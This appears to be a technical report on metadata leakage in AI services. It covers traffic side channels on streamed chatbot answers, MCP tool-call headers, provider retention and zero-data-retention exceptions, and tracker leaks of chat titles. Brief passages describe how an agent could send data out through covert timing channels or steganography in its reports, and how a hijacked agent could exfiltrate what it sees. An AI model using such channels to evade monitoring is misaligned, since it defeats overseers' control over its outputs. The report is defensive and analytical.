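# Metadata Leakage in AI Systems: Traffic, Timing and Tool Calls in Agent Monitoring and Model Weight Security

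## What metadata is and who can see it

Metadata is data about a communication other than its content, such as the size of a message, when it was sent, in which direction, between which endpoints, and how many others were sent with it. An itemised phone bill, for example, lists only numbers, times and durations, but a month of calls to a cancer clinic suggests that the caller or someone close to them has cancer. Traffic analysis means inferring facts from such records without reading the content. Using a trained classifier to recognise a particular model, topic, agent or task by its traffic pattern is usually called fingerprinting.

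AI systems produce a lot of metadata because of how they work. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Providers count tokens and usually bill by them, so every exchange leaves a token count even if nobody keeps the text. Because a long answer takes a while to finish, most chat services stream it, sending it piece by piece as the model generates it. A streamed answer therefore crosses the network as a series of small packets whose sizes and spacing follow the text as it appears.

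An AI model is a very large collection of learned numbers, called model weights. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without the company that trained it. This report covers weights because the people who guard them face the related problem of noticing or preventing transfers disguised as ordinary traffic.

### What encryption leaves visible

Nearly all traffic to AI services travels under TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". It encrypts data between two machines so that nobody in between can read or alter it. McCanna's *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* explains that TLS hides the path of the address, the headers and the body of a request, but normally leaves the hostname, the part of the address that identifies the site, visible. The hostname is sent unencrypted in the DNS lookup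 that turns it into a numeric address, and again in the server name indication field of the opening TLS message. Newer standards can encrypt both. The numeric address stays visible regardless, because it is needed to deliver the packets.

An on-path observer is anyone who can record encrypted packets between two parties, such as an internet provider, an employer's network team, the operator of a hotel's wifi or an intelligence agency with a tap on a cable. These observers can see the packets' sizes, times, directions and destinations. When a chatbot streams its answers, that can be enough to identify the topic of a conversation, according to papers whose abstracts the cryptographer Schneier collected in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (February 2026).

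TLS protection also ends at the first machine that decrypts the traffic, which may not belong to the company that provides the service. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, for requests to its American and European regional addresses, so that decryption happens inside the chosen region. That's sensible, but assessors still have to establish where decryption takes place and who runs the equipment there, as well as whether the connection is encrypted.

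### Agents and tool calls

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. To open a file or a web page, the model has to write a tool call, a request to outside software that gives a tool name and some arguments. The program around the model carries out the call and returns the result as text for the model to read. A single task can take dozens of these rounds. Each round sends another request to the model provider, and many also open a connection to a third party.

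Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). *MCP Is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026) describes it as a practical way to connect AI applications to tools, data and services. The version dated 28 July 2026 changed where some of the metadata sits. In the sample request that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with it, an agent asks a search tool about otters. The headers contain the kind of request and the name of the tool, and the body contains the search term and the name and version of the program making the call.

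MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains that the new headers, which are compulsory for requests over the web, were added so that a load balancer (the machine that spreads requests across servers) can route a call without parsing its body. The same release documents fixed tracing keys that let monitoring software follow one request from service to service. TLS encrypts headers too, so an on-path observer gains nothing from these changes. But any equipment behind the point of decryption can now log which tools an agent uses without reading the arguments.

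This mostly helps defenders, because they can monitor activity without reading the content. But tool names deserve some thought, because they can reveal a good deal even when every argument is deleted. A tool named after a register of HIV prescriptions reveals far more than one called "search_issues".

### Side channels, covert channels and steganography

People confuse three common terms for unwanted leaks in this field. The terms differ in whether someone is sending information deliberately and whether the path is meant for communication.

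A side channel is a leak that nobody intends. For example, a provider that streams an answer to deliver the text promptly accidentally gives away information through the packet sizes. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that someone uses to send information on purpose, as when a program signals to an accomplice by loading and unloading a shared processor. Steganography is also deliberate, but it uses a path meant for communication and hides the message inside ordinary-looking content that is allowed to pass. For example, an agent could work a password into the wording of a routine status report.

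The same physical signal can be a side channel or a covert channel. Pauses between an agent's tool calls are a side channel if they merely reflect how long the work took, and a covert channel if the agent chooses their lengths to encode a message. When a defender pads the system's packets or delays its answers, an honest system doesn't react, but a deliberate sender can look for a way around these defences.

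The standard starting point for the problem of the deliberate sender is *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). It imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on confidential data and wants to be sure that the service passes nothing to anyone but the customer. Lampson called this the confinement problem. He noted that a service that works badly leaves the customer with wrong outputs as evidence for a complaint, while one that leaks generally leaves no sign.

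Lampson listed ways a service can leak data. The service can keep the data in memory until its owner calls it, write the data to a file its owner can read, or send its owner a message. It can also open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects from the file's locks. Finally, it can vary how much it computes and how much it reads from disk, which changes the system's performance in ways that a program running at the same time can detect.

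The best-known item on the list is the bill. The service's owner needs a copy to get paid, so a service could encode the customer's data in the charges. Lampson wrote that restricting the form of bills could cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. He called the bill a "legitimate" channel because it is meant to carry information to the owner, and kept "covert" for things like system load that were never intended to carry any. By the two questions above, a message hidden in the bill is closer to steganography. The example is still relevant because AI services charge by the token and a model partly determines how long its answers are.

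Lampson's sufficient rule for confining a program was total isolation, meaning that the program calls no other program. He thought this impractical because even the operating system's routine handling of memory and disks can leak information. He proposed a workable alternative called masking, in which the caller, not the confined program, determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. Where masking adds too much overhead, the customer can accept some leakage and bound the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding gets information through a noisy channel as long as the program has any effect on it, though the rate may be very low. Later researchers developed this into a formal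 analysis of covert channels.

Two current defences of AI systems closely resemble these ideas. An egress limit caps how much data may leave a server or network in a given time, which bounds capacity without anyone needing to find every channel first. Inference verification recomputes a model's answers on a trusted machine and compares them with those the serving machine returned. This is close to masking, since a trusted party works out for itself what the output should have been.

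### Who sees what

An assessment of a deployment starts by listing the observers and the signals each one receives in normal operation. The table gives a generic version of this list, and some entries will differ for a particular deployment.

| Observer | Sizes and times | Destinations | Token counts | Tool names and arguments | Account data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-path observer | For every encrypted packet | Hostname or numeric address | An estimate at best, from packet sizes | Neither, though a remote tool's hostname may identify the tool | The customer's network address |
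| Other customers on the same servers | Only for their own requests, which shared load and shared caches can slow or speed up | None | Their own | None | None |
| Tool operator | For calls to its own tool | Where each call came from | None | Both, for its own tool | The credential the agent used; the client's name and version |
| Cloud host | For all traffic in and out of the machines it rents out | All of them | If it also serves the model | If it also serves the model | Billing account |
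| Model provider | For every request and answer | The customer's address, and any server the provider contacts for the customer | Exact | Both, because the model writes them | Login, organisation, billing |
| The agent itself | For the files and results it reads; times if it has a clock | Those it requests | If the surrounding software reports them | Both | Whatever credentials and settings its environment exposes |

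The row for the cloud host covers two different roles, since a host may only rent out machines or may run the model as its own service. Anthropic's *API and data retention* distinguishes these roles by contract. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company is the data processor and its retention terms apply. On Microsoft's Foundry and on Anthropic's own platform inside Amazon's cloud, Anthropic is the processor. Two customers who use Claude through Amazon may therefore have different observers.

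As the table suggests, other customers are mostly harmless. They receive no information about anyone else directly. They can only observe the timing of their own requests, which can change when a server is busy or has already stored the computation for a similar prompt.

The agent is on the list because, unlike the other observers, it can also act on what it sees. If a hostile web page takes control of it, or if it learned bad habits in training, it could send anything in its row elsewhere.

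### One request to a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out why a payment test keeps failing. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes the agent's connections as of May 2026 in enough detail to follow the request from prompt to answer.

The agent program runs on the developer's machine and stores a plaintext transcript of the session there, for 30 days by default. Anyone who can read the developer's home directory can therefore read the whole session without intercepting network traffic. The program sends the prompt and the relevant code to the model provider over TLS. The model provider receives all of it in readable form, linked to the developer's account, and can count the tokens exactly. The developer's internet provider sees a hostname and packet sizes.

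The model first calls a tool to run the tests. The tool runs on the laptop, and no outsider receives its name. But the program then sends the test output to the provider for the next step. An on-path observer can record a pause about as long as the test run, followed by an upload that is larger for longer output. The provider receives the output itself, including file names and error messages.

Next the model requests a page from the payment library's documentation. Before fetching it, the program sends the page's hostname, but not its full address or contents, to Anthropic, which checks the hostname against a list of unsafe sites. The program stores the result for five minutes. When it fetches the page, the documentation site receives the page's full address and the network address the request came from.

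Anthropic learns almost nothing new from this check when it serves the model itself, because the model chose the page. It learns more when another provider serves the model. If a bank uses Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, its prompts go to Amazon, and Claude Code's telemetry to Anthropic is off by default. But the hostname check still goes to Anthropic, whichever provider serves the model. The setting that switches off other non-essential traffic doesn't stop the check, though a separate setting does. The desktop app has different defaults. When a customer points it at a cloud host, Anthropic receives no conversation content but does get crash reports, product analytics and the same domain checks unless the customer turns them off. A company that believes it sends Anthropic nothing may therefore be sending it a running list of the sites its agents visit.

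Suppose the model then searches the team's issue tracker through MCP. The tracker's operator gets the tool name, the search terms, the credential and the time. The operator does not get the conversation that led to the search, although terms like "double charge refund failure" make that conversation easy to guess.

While the answer streams back to the developer, the program is also sending data on latency, reliability and usage patterns to Anthropic, without code or file paths, and error logs to Sentry, a separate company that few people would think to include in their inventory. Users can opt out of both. If the developer runs the feedback command, the entire conversation, including code, goes to Anthropic, which keeps it for five years.

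If the session instead runs in Anthropic's cloud, the agent works on a copy of the repository in a virtual machine, and all outbound traffic passes through a proxy that keeps an audit log. This gives Anthropic a full record of destinations, while an on-path observer near the developer now sees little more than a connection to Anthropic.

### What providers keep, and what "zero data retention" means

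Encryption in transit doesn't limit what the receiver stores. For most uses of its API, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, responses and metadata derived from them, such as the results of misuse classifiers. In May 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Code data from commercial customers for a standard period of 30 days, and data from consumers who let it train on their data for five years.

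Customers with stricter needs can apply for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer. Despite its name, ZDR does not rule out all retention, so anyone assessing it should review the exceptions.

Metadata is the largest exception to zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI defines "system data" as account data, metadata and usage data that contain no customer content, including analytics, usage statistics and billing information. Under ZDR, OpenAI removes customer content from its logs but doesn't promise to remove system data. Its commitments about the region where it stores a customer's data don't cover system data either. Under Anthropic's version of ZDR, Anthropic may keep usage statistics from Claude Code if the customer has switched on metrics logging, and it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

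OpenAI and Anthropic also keep some technical data from requests. OpenAI may hold encrypted key/value tensors, the intermediate numbers a model computes from a prompt, for up to 24 hours so that repeated prompts take less computation. Anthropic holds the equivalent in memory and deletes it when it expires. Its optional diagnostics for that cache briefly keep a fingerprint made of cryptographic hashes and estimated token counts. Both companies also treat output schemas, the templates that specify which fields a model fills in, separately from content. OpenAI counts them as system data, while Anthropic caches them for up to 24 hours after their last use and warns healthcare customers not to put patient information in them. The same caution makes sense for any customer whose field names would reveal sensitive information.

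Providers can also retain content under ZDR. Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag the session, and OpenAI retains images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. At both companies, ZDR does not cover features that need storage to work, such as uploaded files and batch jobs. At Anthropic, the exclusions also include the connector through which the company itself contacts MCP servers. Anthropic tells ZDR customers not to rely on the interface to block such features, so an engineer can switch one on and use it without ZDR coverage. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* notes that developers also lose coverage when they log in with a personal account. Administrators can prevent this with a setting that forces the right login. Data that an agent sends to an outside MCP server falls under that server's policy.

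Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable class of models for 30 days, even for customers who had ZDR. The company argues that some misuse shows up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets past the model's safeguards, and each may look innocent alone. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. Approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

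Regulated industries disliked this, and both companies responded by moving the stored content to the customer's side. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the activity data can stay in the customer's cloud account, automated systems scan a rolling window of it, and alerts go to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar scheme in which OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. These designs keep conversations from the provider, but the provider can still receive sensitive metadata. Most pharmaceutical companies, for example, would not want outsiders to know that an alert marked "biological, severe" had been recorded against them.

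### Where metadata ends and content begins

Some of what people call metadata is really content in an unusual place. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this happens. The Stony Brook University researchers audited the websites of 42 AI chat services in May 2026, 25 of them general and 17 built for education, health or legal questions. They typed known prompts into each site from a clean browser and searched the outgoing requests for the prompt text or the service's title for the conversation. They counted a hit only when the text went to an outside analytics or advertising company.

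Twenty-one of the 42 services sent conversation titles to such trackers, and nine sent users' prompts word for word. On You.com, a single prompt led to an average of 92 requests to Google that contained the prompt. One health service passed on a message about anxiety and trouble sleeping.

As far as the researchers could reconstruct, the cause was ordinary web tracking. They used a modified browser that logs every action of a page's scripts, and found tracking scripts reading the page title and reporting it, as they do on any website. On a shop's site, the title names a product, but chat services give each conversation its own page and generate the title from the user's prompt, so it summarizes what the person asked. A web developer would call the title page metadata, but by the definition used here it is content, and the tracker can read it without inferring anything.

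Of the 13 general services that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, in plain or scrambled form. In eight of those 11 cases, the company that received the email address also received the title or prompt. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, put the conversation's title and the user's email in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance.

The team measured websites at default settings with all consent requests accepted, from one location over two weeks, so the results don't extend to mobile apps. They also go out of date quickly, since ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers in question before the team ran its follow-up experiment. Other studies support the finding. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, examined nine services on web and mobile and found that several disclosed titles, prompts and screenshots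 to third parties. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of 20 chatbots, found that 15 exposed the web address or identifier of a conversation to advertising and analytics companies.

Whether an identifier counts as metadata depends on what its holder can do with it. A conversation's web address is ordinarily metadata because it shows only that the conversation exists. However, Oliveira and colleagues found that some providers put no access control on these links, so a tracker with the address could read the whole conversation.

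Disclosure of this kind is also much easier to stop than inference from traffic. A service can remove the script, give every conversation the same page title, or put a login in front of the link. Users can also limit the disclosure themselves. *Tracking Conversations* tested the private or temporary modes of ten services, and in all ten, switching the mode on ended all the exposure of content and identity that the study could detect. None of these measures changes the size or timing of encrypted packets, which inference from traffic relies on.

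## Measuring what encrypted chat traffic reveals

### Why a streamed answer has a shape

Encryption hides the characters in a message but not how many there are. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that with the ciphers modern TLS uses, an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. If a service sends each token in its own message, the size of each message reveals the length of its token.

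*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that answers "I need more details about your rash." The sentence has eight tokens, most of which include the space before the word, and their lengths are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1. An on-path observer sees only these lengths, which fit a great many sentences. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter ones, so filling the blanks in "She has a … and a …" with one of each gives nearly 800,000 possible sentences. But most completions make no sense in context, and chatbots reuse many stock phrases, which narrows the choice much further.

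Tokens also arrive at uneven intervals. A model runs a new computation for each one, and the time this takes depends on the model's size and design, the hardware and how busy the server is. Some services also use shortcuts that speed up generation, especially for predictable text. Encryption adds almost no delay, so an observer sees roughly the same intervals, apart from some network jitter.

### From keystrokes to chatbots

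Other software had the same weaknesses long before chatbots. SSH, a protocol for working on a remote computer over an encrypted connection, sends each keystroke in its own packet as soon as the user presses the key, so the gaps between packets match the gaps between keystrokes. Song, Wagner and Tian measured how long people took to type 142 pairs of characters in *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH* (2001). Pairs typed with two hands took less than 150 milliseconds, while pairs typed with one hand, and particularly with one finger, tended to take longer. In ten tests with random eight-character passwords, these timings cut the number of guesses an attacker would need by a factor of about 50.

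The typing times could come from someone other than the victim. Song and colleagues compared two people and found that three-quarters of the character pairs took both of them about the same time to type. Qiu, Chuang and colleagues note in *KeyTAR* that keystroke timing has since become a common case study in side-channel research.

Website fingerprinting uses patterns in encrypted traffic to identify which page someone is visiting. Each page has its own mixture of text, images and scripts, so loading it produces a characteristic sequence of packets. Mathews, Holland and colleagues report in *SoK* that recent attacks perform very well even against Tor, which relays traffic through several machines to hide who is visiting which site.

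Weiss and colleagues extended this line of work to chatbots. They trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths back into English and tested it on 10,000 answers from GPT-4. According to the detailed results, it accurately reconstructed 27% of opening segments (roughly the first sentence of each answer) and inferred the topic of 53%. The abstract reports these figures as percentages of responses. Openings are the easiest part to reconstruct because they contain so many set phrases. Over whole answers, the system inferred the topic in 38% of cases and came close to the exact wording in 9%.

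Their definition of success was also fairly generous. They counted a reconstruction as a success if it scored above 0.5 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. A survey of 100 people supported this threshold, since most participants thought that sentences above it gave away the content or topic. But one of the successes turned a sentence about alcohol and liver function into one about alcohol and sleep patterns, a difference that would matter to an insurer.

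The success rate for openings fell from 53% to 28% on topics unlike those in the training data. On traffic captured from real services, it ranged from 30% to 53% for OpenAI's and Microsoft's assistants, and was 18% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. The system was trained only on GPT-4's answers but still worked on Microsoft's Copilot, so the training data again didn't have to come from the target. Most of the companies that Weiss and colleagues contacted changed their systems within a month, mainly to obscure token lengths.

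### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, published *Whisper Leak* in November 2025. Their classifiers detected whether a prompt was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. This is easier than recovering the text of an answer, which they did not attempt, and probably closer to what a censor would want. Detecting a topic also doesn't depend on the length of each token, so it can succeed against services that send tokens in groups.

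The researchers used a language model to write 100 questions about the legality of money laundering, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each question 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. For background traffic, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They added random spaces to vary the repeated queries, which made caching by the provider less likely to distort the timing. They recorded the encrypted answers and trained three kinds of classifier on the packet sizes, the times between packets, or both. In each of five trials, they held back 20 of the 100 target questions for testing, so a classifier couldn't succeed by memorising particular questions.

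Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are target conversations. A classifier with a strict threshold flags few conversations and is usually right about them, while a looser threshold raises recall and generally lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. An area of 100% means the classifier separates target conversations from the rest perfectly. Random guessing would score around 50% here, because target conversations made up nearly half of the test.

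Scores for the 28 models ranged from 71% to 100%. The paper reports 17 models above 98% in its text, but its results table shows 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. For most models, classifiers using sizes alone did nearly as well as those using both sizes and times. For Mistral Large, for instance, the best classifier scored 100% using sizes and 64% using times. Times were slightly more informative than sizes for Google's Gemini models, which sent text in much larger groups.

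The same model could also leak different amounts on different hosts. GPT-4o mini scored 98.6% on OpenAI's own service and 93.4% on Microsoft's. An assessor should therefore test the service a company uses rather than rely on a result for the same model on another host.

Almost half the conversations in the test are about money laundering, a much higher share than in real life. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 background conversations for each target conversation. The table shows some of these projections.

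| Model and host | Area under the curve | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 93.4% | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
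| GPT-4o, Microsoft | 90.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For 17 of the 28 models, projected precision was 100% at 20% recall, meaning an observer could identify one in five of the people who asked about money laundering without any false alarms. Eight models still had 100% precision at 50% recall. Eight other models never exceeded 2.3% precision at any of the recall levels.

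Grouping tokens explains some of the variation between models. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time and was among the hardest to classify. But the classifier still reached 100% precision at 20% recall on Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent four or five at a time, while Amazon's Nova Pro seems to have sent tokens one at a time and leaked very little. McDonald and Bar Or suggest differences in architecture as one possible reason.

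All these measurements were made before OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed defences between August and October 2025. They show what undefended streams leaked, and most of the models tested now have successors.

### Why rare topics are hard to find

Precision drops suddenly in parts of the table. For Claude 3 Haiku, it falls from 100% at 5% recall to 1.2% at 20% recall. These drops occur because precision depends heavily on how rare the target is (the base rate).

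Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is about the target topic, and that a classifier detects 90% of those. In a million conversations there are 100 targets, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also examines 999,900 other conversations. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of these, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and only 90 of the 1,090 flagged conversations are on target. As a formula, with base rate *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

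precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| False-positive rate | Correct flags per million conversations | False alarms per million conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

At this base rate, more than nine in ten of the people flagged would have asked about something else, even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

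This matters for *Whisper Leak* because its test was too small to measure such low rates. For GPT-4.1 mini, a single false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations, a fifth of the 11,716 that McDonald and Bar Or collected, would produce the precision of 10.5% at 50% recall. The entries of 100% would then mean no false alarms among those 2,340. That is a good result, but by the usual statistical rule it only shows, with 95% confidence, that the true false-positive rate is below about 0.13%. At that rate and 50% recall, precision would be about 4%, so the published 100% is compatible with anything from about 4% upwards. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% with the same confidence would take about 300,000 background conversations without a false alarm.

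McDonald and Bar Or say that the projections extrapolate from the test data and should be read conservatively. In its public account of the work, Microsoft writes that an observer could "reliably identify" people who ask about sensitive topics, but later warns that the precision figures are projections, limited by the volume and diversity of the data. The warning deserves more weight than the claim. A provider that tests its own service should always publish the number of background conversations alongside the precision.

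The same traffic stream can be nearly useless for mass surveillance and still quite dangerous to someone the authorities already suspect, because the classifier's precision depends on the base rate. If an observer is watching one journalist and thinks any given conversation has a one in ten chance of being about a leaked document, the classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate has a precision of 99%.

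### Recognising the model and the type of request

McDonald and Bar Or trained separate classifiers for each model, so an observer using this approach would also need to know which model was answering. The hostname usually identifies the provider but not the model. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues tested whether the traffic itself identifies the model. Most of their benchmark concerns ordinary chat, but it also covers teams of agents.

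The researchers wrote 60 prompts, ten each for summarization, code generation, mathematical reasoning, logical reasoning, technical explanation and adversarial requests. They sent every prompt 100 times to each of ten models, for a total of 60,000 interactions. They computed 168 statistics from each traffic recording, covering the sizes, times, directions and order of the packets but not network addresses. They then trained a classifier on the statistics from some of the prompts and tested whether it could identify which model had answered other prompts.

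The headline result, given in the abstract and introduction, is a balanced accuracy of 97.7%. Balanced accuracy is the share of each model's recordings that the classifier labels correctly, averaged over all ten models, so a classifier can't score well just by favouring a common answer. Guessing would give 10%. The detailed analysis, which used one recording for each pairing of model and prompt, gives 95.7%, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

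Most of the information was in what Pouryousef and colleagues call bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. The size, duration and spacing of bursts depend on how the server splits up the answer. Burst statistics alone identified the model 94% of the time, compared with 30% for statistics on total volume and direction.

As with GPT-4o mini on its two hosts, the fingerprint depends on more than the model's architecture. It also reflects the model's training, how it divides text into tokens, and the software that sends the answer. Two of the ten models were built on the same 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, one of them with extra training in scientific reasoning, and the classifier told them apart almost perfectly. It most often confused a Microsoft Phi model with one based on Meta's Llama, although their architectures differ.

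Pouryousef and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model to identify the type of request, then tested it on prompts it hadn't been trained on. Using only the packets from the server, the classifiers identified the right category 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. (The abstract gives 76.7%, which the detailed results don't support.) The researchers excluded the user's packets because prompt length makes the task partly trivial. A request to summarize a text has to include the text, so the median summarization request was 1,388 bytes, compared with 78 for a maths problem. Request length alone gave 51.7% accuracy.

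The classifiers most often confused code generation with mathematical reasoning, both of which tend to produce long, multi-step answers. This suggests that traffic reflects the form of an answer as well as its subject. Learning that someone is asking for code also tells an observer much less than learning what the code is for.

### Putting a number on the leak

Accuracy depends partly on how good a classifier is, and a better one might extract more from the same packets. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore also estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They wrote *M* for the model and *X* for the observed traffic:

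I(*X*; *M*) = H(*M*) − H(*M* | *X*)

H(*M*) is the uncertainty about the model before seeing any traffic, and H(*M* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

Burst sizes in the answers carried 3.02 of those 3.32 bits. The remaining 0.30 bits of uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about 1.2 equally likely models, down from ten. The times between packets carried 1.68 bits, about half the total.

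Mutual information also limits how accurate any classifier can be. Fano's inequality converts the remaining uncertainty, here 0.30 bits, into a minimum error rate of about 3%, so no classifier that used only burst sizes could exceed roughly 97% accuracy on this set of models. Pouryousef and colleagues' burst-size classifier reached 86.9%. The 3.02 bits is an estimate that treats the burst statistics as independent once the model is known, which is only approximately true.

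Song and colleagues had used the same measure in 2001. They found that the time between two keystrokes gave about 1.2 bits of information about which pair of keys the user had pressed, out of the 7.1 bits needed to identify one of 142 pairs. An eight-character password has seven such pairs, so the information adds up. Their 50-fold reduction in guesses corresponds to 5.7 bits.

The measure can mislead a risk assessment because it depends on what the observer didn't already know. If a company publicly announces that it uses a single model, an observer has no uncertainty about the model for the traffic to reduce, so the measured leak is zero bits, however distinctive the traffic.

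Average leakage can also be misleading when a topic is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, the uncertainty about whether a conversation is on that topic is about 0.0015 bits. Even a perfect classifier can't leak more than this on average, because the answer is nearly always no. An assessor who looked only at the average would conclude that nothing was wrong, although the classifier would expose every person who asked about money laundering. For sensitive topics, recall and the false-positive rate are more useful measures.

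Readers should be cautious about the burst sizes because the size of the smallest burst in an answer hardly varied for a given model and took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues think this may come from fixed records that the serving software sends, such as a closing message or metadata. A record containing the model's name, for example, would have a constant length for each model. If something like this explains much of the 3.02 bits, a provider could remove it with a small change to the software, and the fingerprint would not carry over to the same model on another service.

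### From the laboratory to a real network

Research on website fingerprinting has faced similar doubts. In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2014), Juarez, Afroz and colleagues objected that the successful attacks on Tor relied on assumptions about users' settings, the attacker's abilities and the web that may not hold in practice. They repeated the attack under conditions that broke these assumptions, and found that factors such as browsing habits and differences in location and software version affected the results. Pouryousef and colleagues accept that laboratory performance may not transfer directly to the real world. As evidence, they cite later work including *Online Website Fingerprinting* (2022), in which Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso evaluated attacks on Tor under real-world conditions.

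The benchmark makes a closed-world assumption, one of those that caused trouble for Tor research. The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* explains that in a closed-world test, the classifier is tested only on pages it has already seen in training. This is realistic if people use the network only for a handful of censored pages. In the benchmark, every recording comes from a model on the list, and if an unlisted model answered, the classifier would still pick a listed one. Lengthening the list from five to 20 models lowered accuracy only from 98.5% to 92.2%, which is reassuring about the method, but the longer test still includes no unlisted models. *Whisper Leak* is more realistic here because its background questions could be about almost anything.

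Both studies used few prompts. The benchmark has 60,000 recordings but only 60 prompts, and repeating a prompt 100 times helps measure random variation in the answers but not how results differ for other prompts. Each test of the request categories used 12 unseen prompts. *Whisper Leak* used 100 phrasings on a single topic and compared them with general questions from Quora. Few of those would have been about financial crime, so the results don't establish that a classifier could distinguish a question about money laundering from one about tax evasion, and a bank's compliance department would ask many of both. Both studies also tested only single questions, not long conversations or uploaded documents.

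Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models themselves, although the benchmark's title refers to cloud services. They downloaded ten fairly small models, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, served them from a single machine with two graphics processors, and recorded the traffic at the earliest point on its path. A commercial provider spreads requests over many machines shared with other customers, and its answers may pass through many networks before an observer records them. These conditions would disturb the timing in particular. Weiss and colleagues, and McDonald and Bar Or, recorded traffic from commercial services, so their evidence is stronger on this point.

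In some ways, however, the benchmark was harder than real life. The classifier didn't get the server's network address, which would normally narrow the choice to one company's models. But Pouryousef and colleagues also made the task easier by assuming that the observer could tell exactly where each interaction began and ended.

The researchers answer the objection about realism mainly with tests under changed conditions. Accuracy in naming the model fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when they wrapped the prompts in extra instructions, and to between 75% and 89% when they changed the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. They conclude that the leak persists beyond a single configuration, which is clearly right, since guessing would be correct only 10% of the time. But the results also support the critics, because one change on an otherwise identical server cut accuracy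 by up to 24 percentage points, and a real observer would face many changes at once.

McDonald and Bar Or describe their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could do, arguing that a determined observer could collect more training data, use better classifiers, follow conversations over several turns, and watch the same user repeatedly. Their evidence supports the point about data. With a larger collection of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's service, all their classifiers improved as the training set grew. Changing the temperature made no statistically significant difference in their tests, so temperature may matter less for recognising a topic than for recognising a model.

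The test results are not a firm lower bound on how well the attack would work in production. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that varied traffic and network noise could make it less effective there. More training data helps when conditions resemble that data, but helps less when the topic or population changes. Weiss and colleagues made the one direct measurement of such a change, and found that the success rate almost halved. Observing the same person repeatedly would help if false alarms were random, but someone whose job involves asking short legal questions could set off the same false alarm every day.

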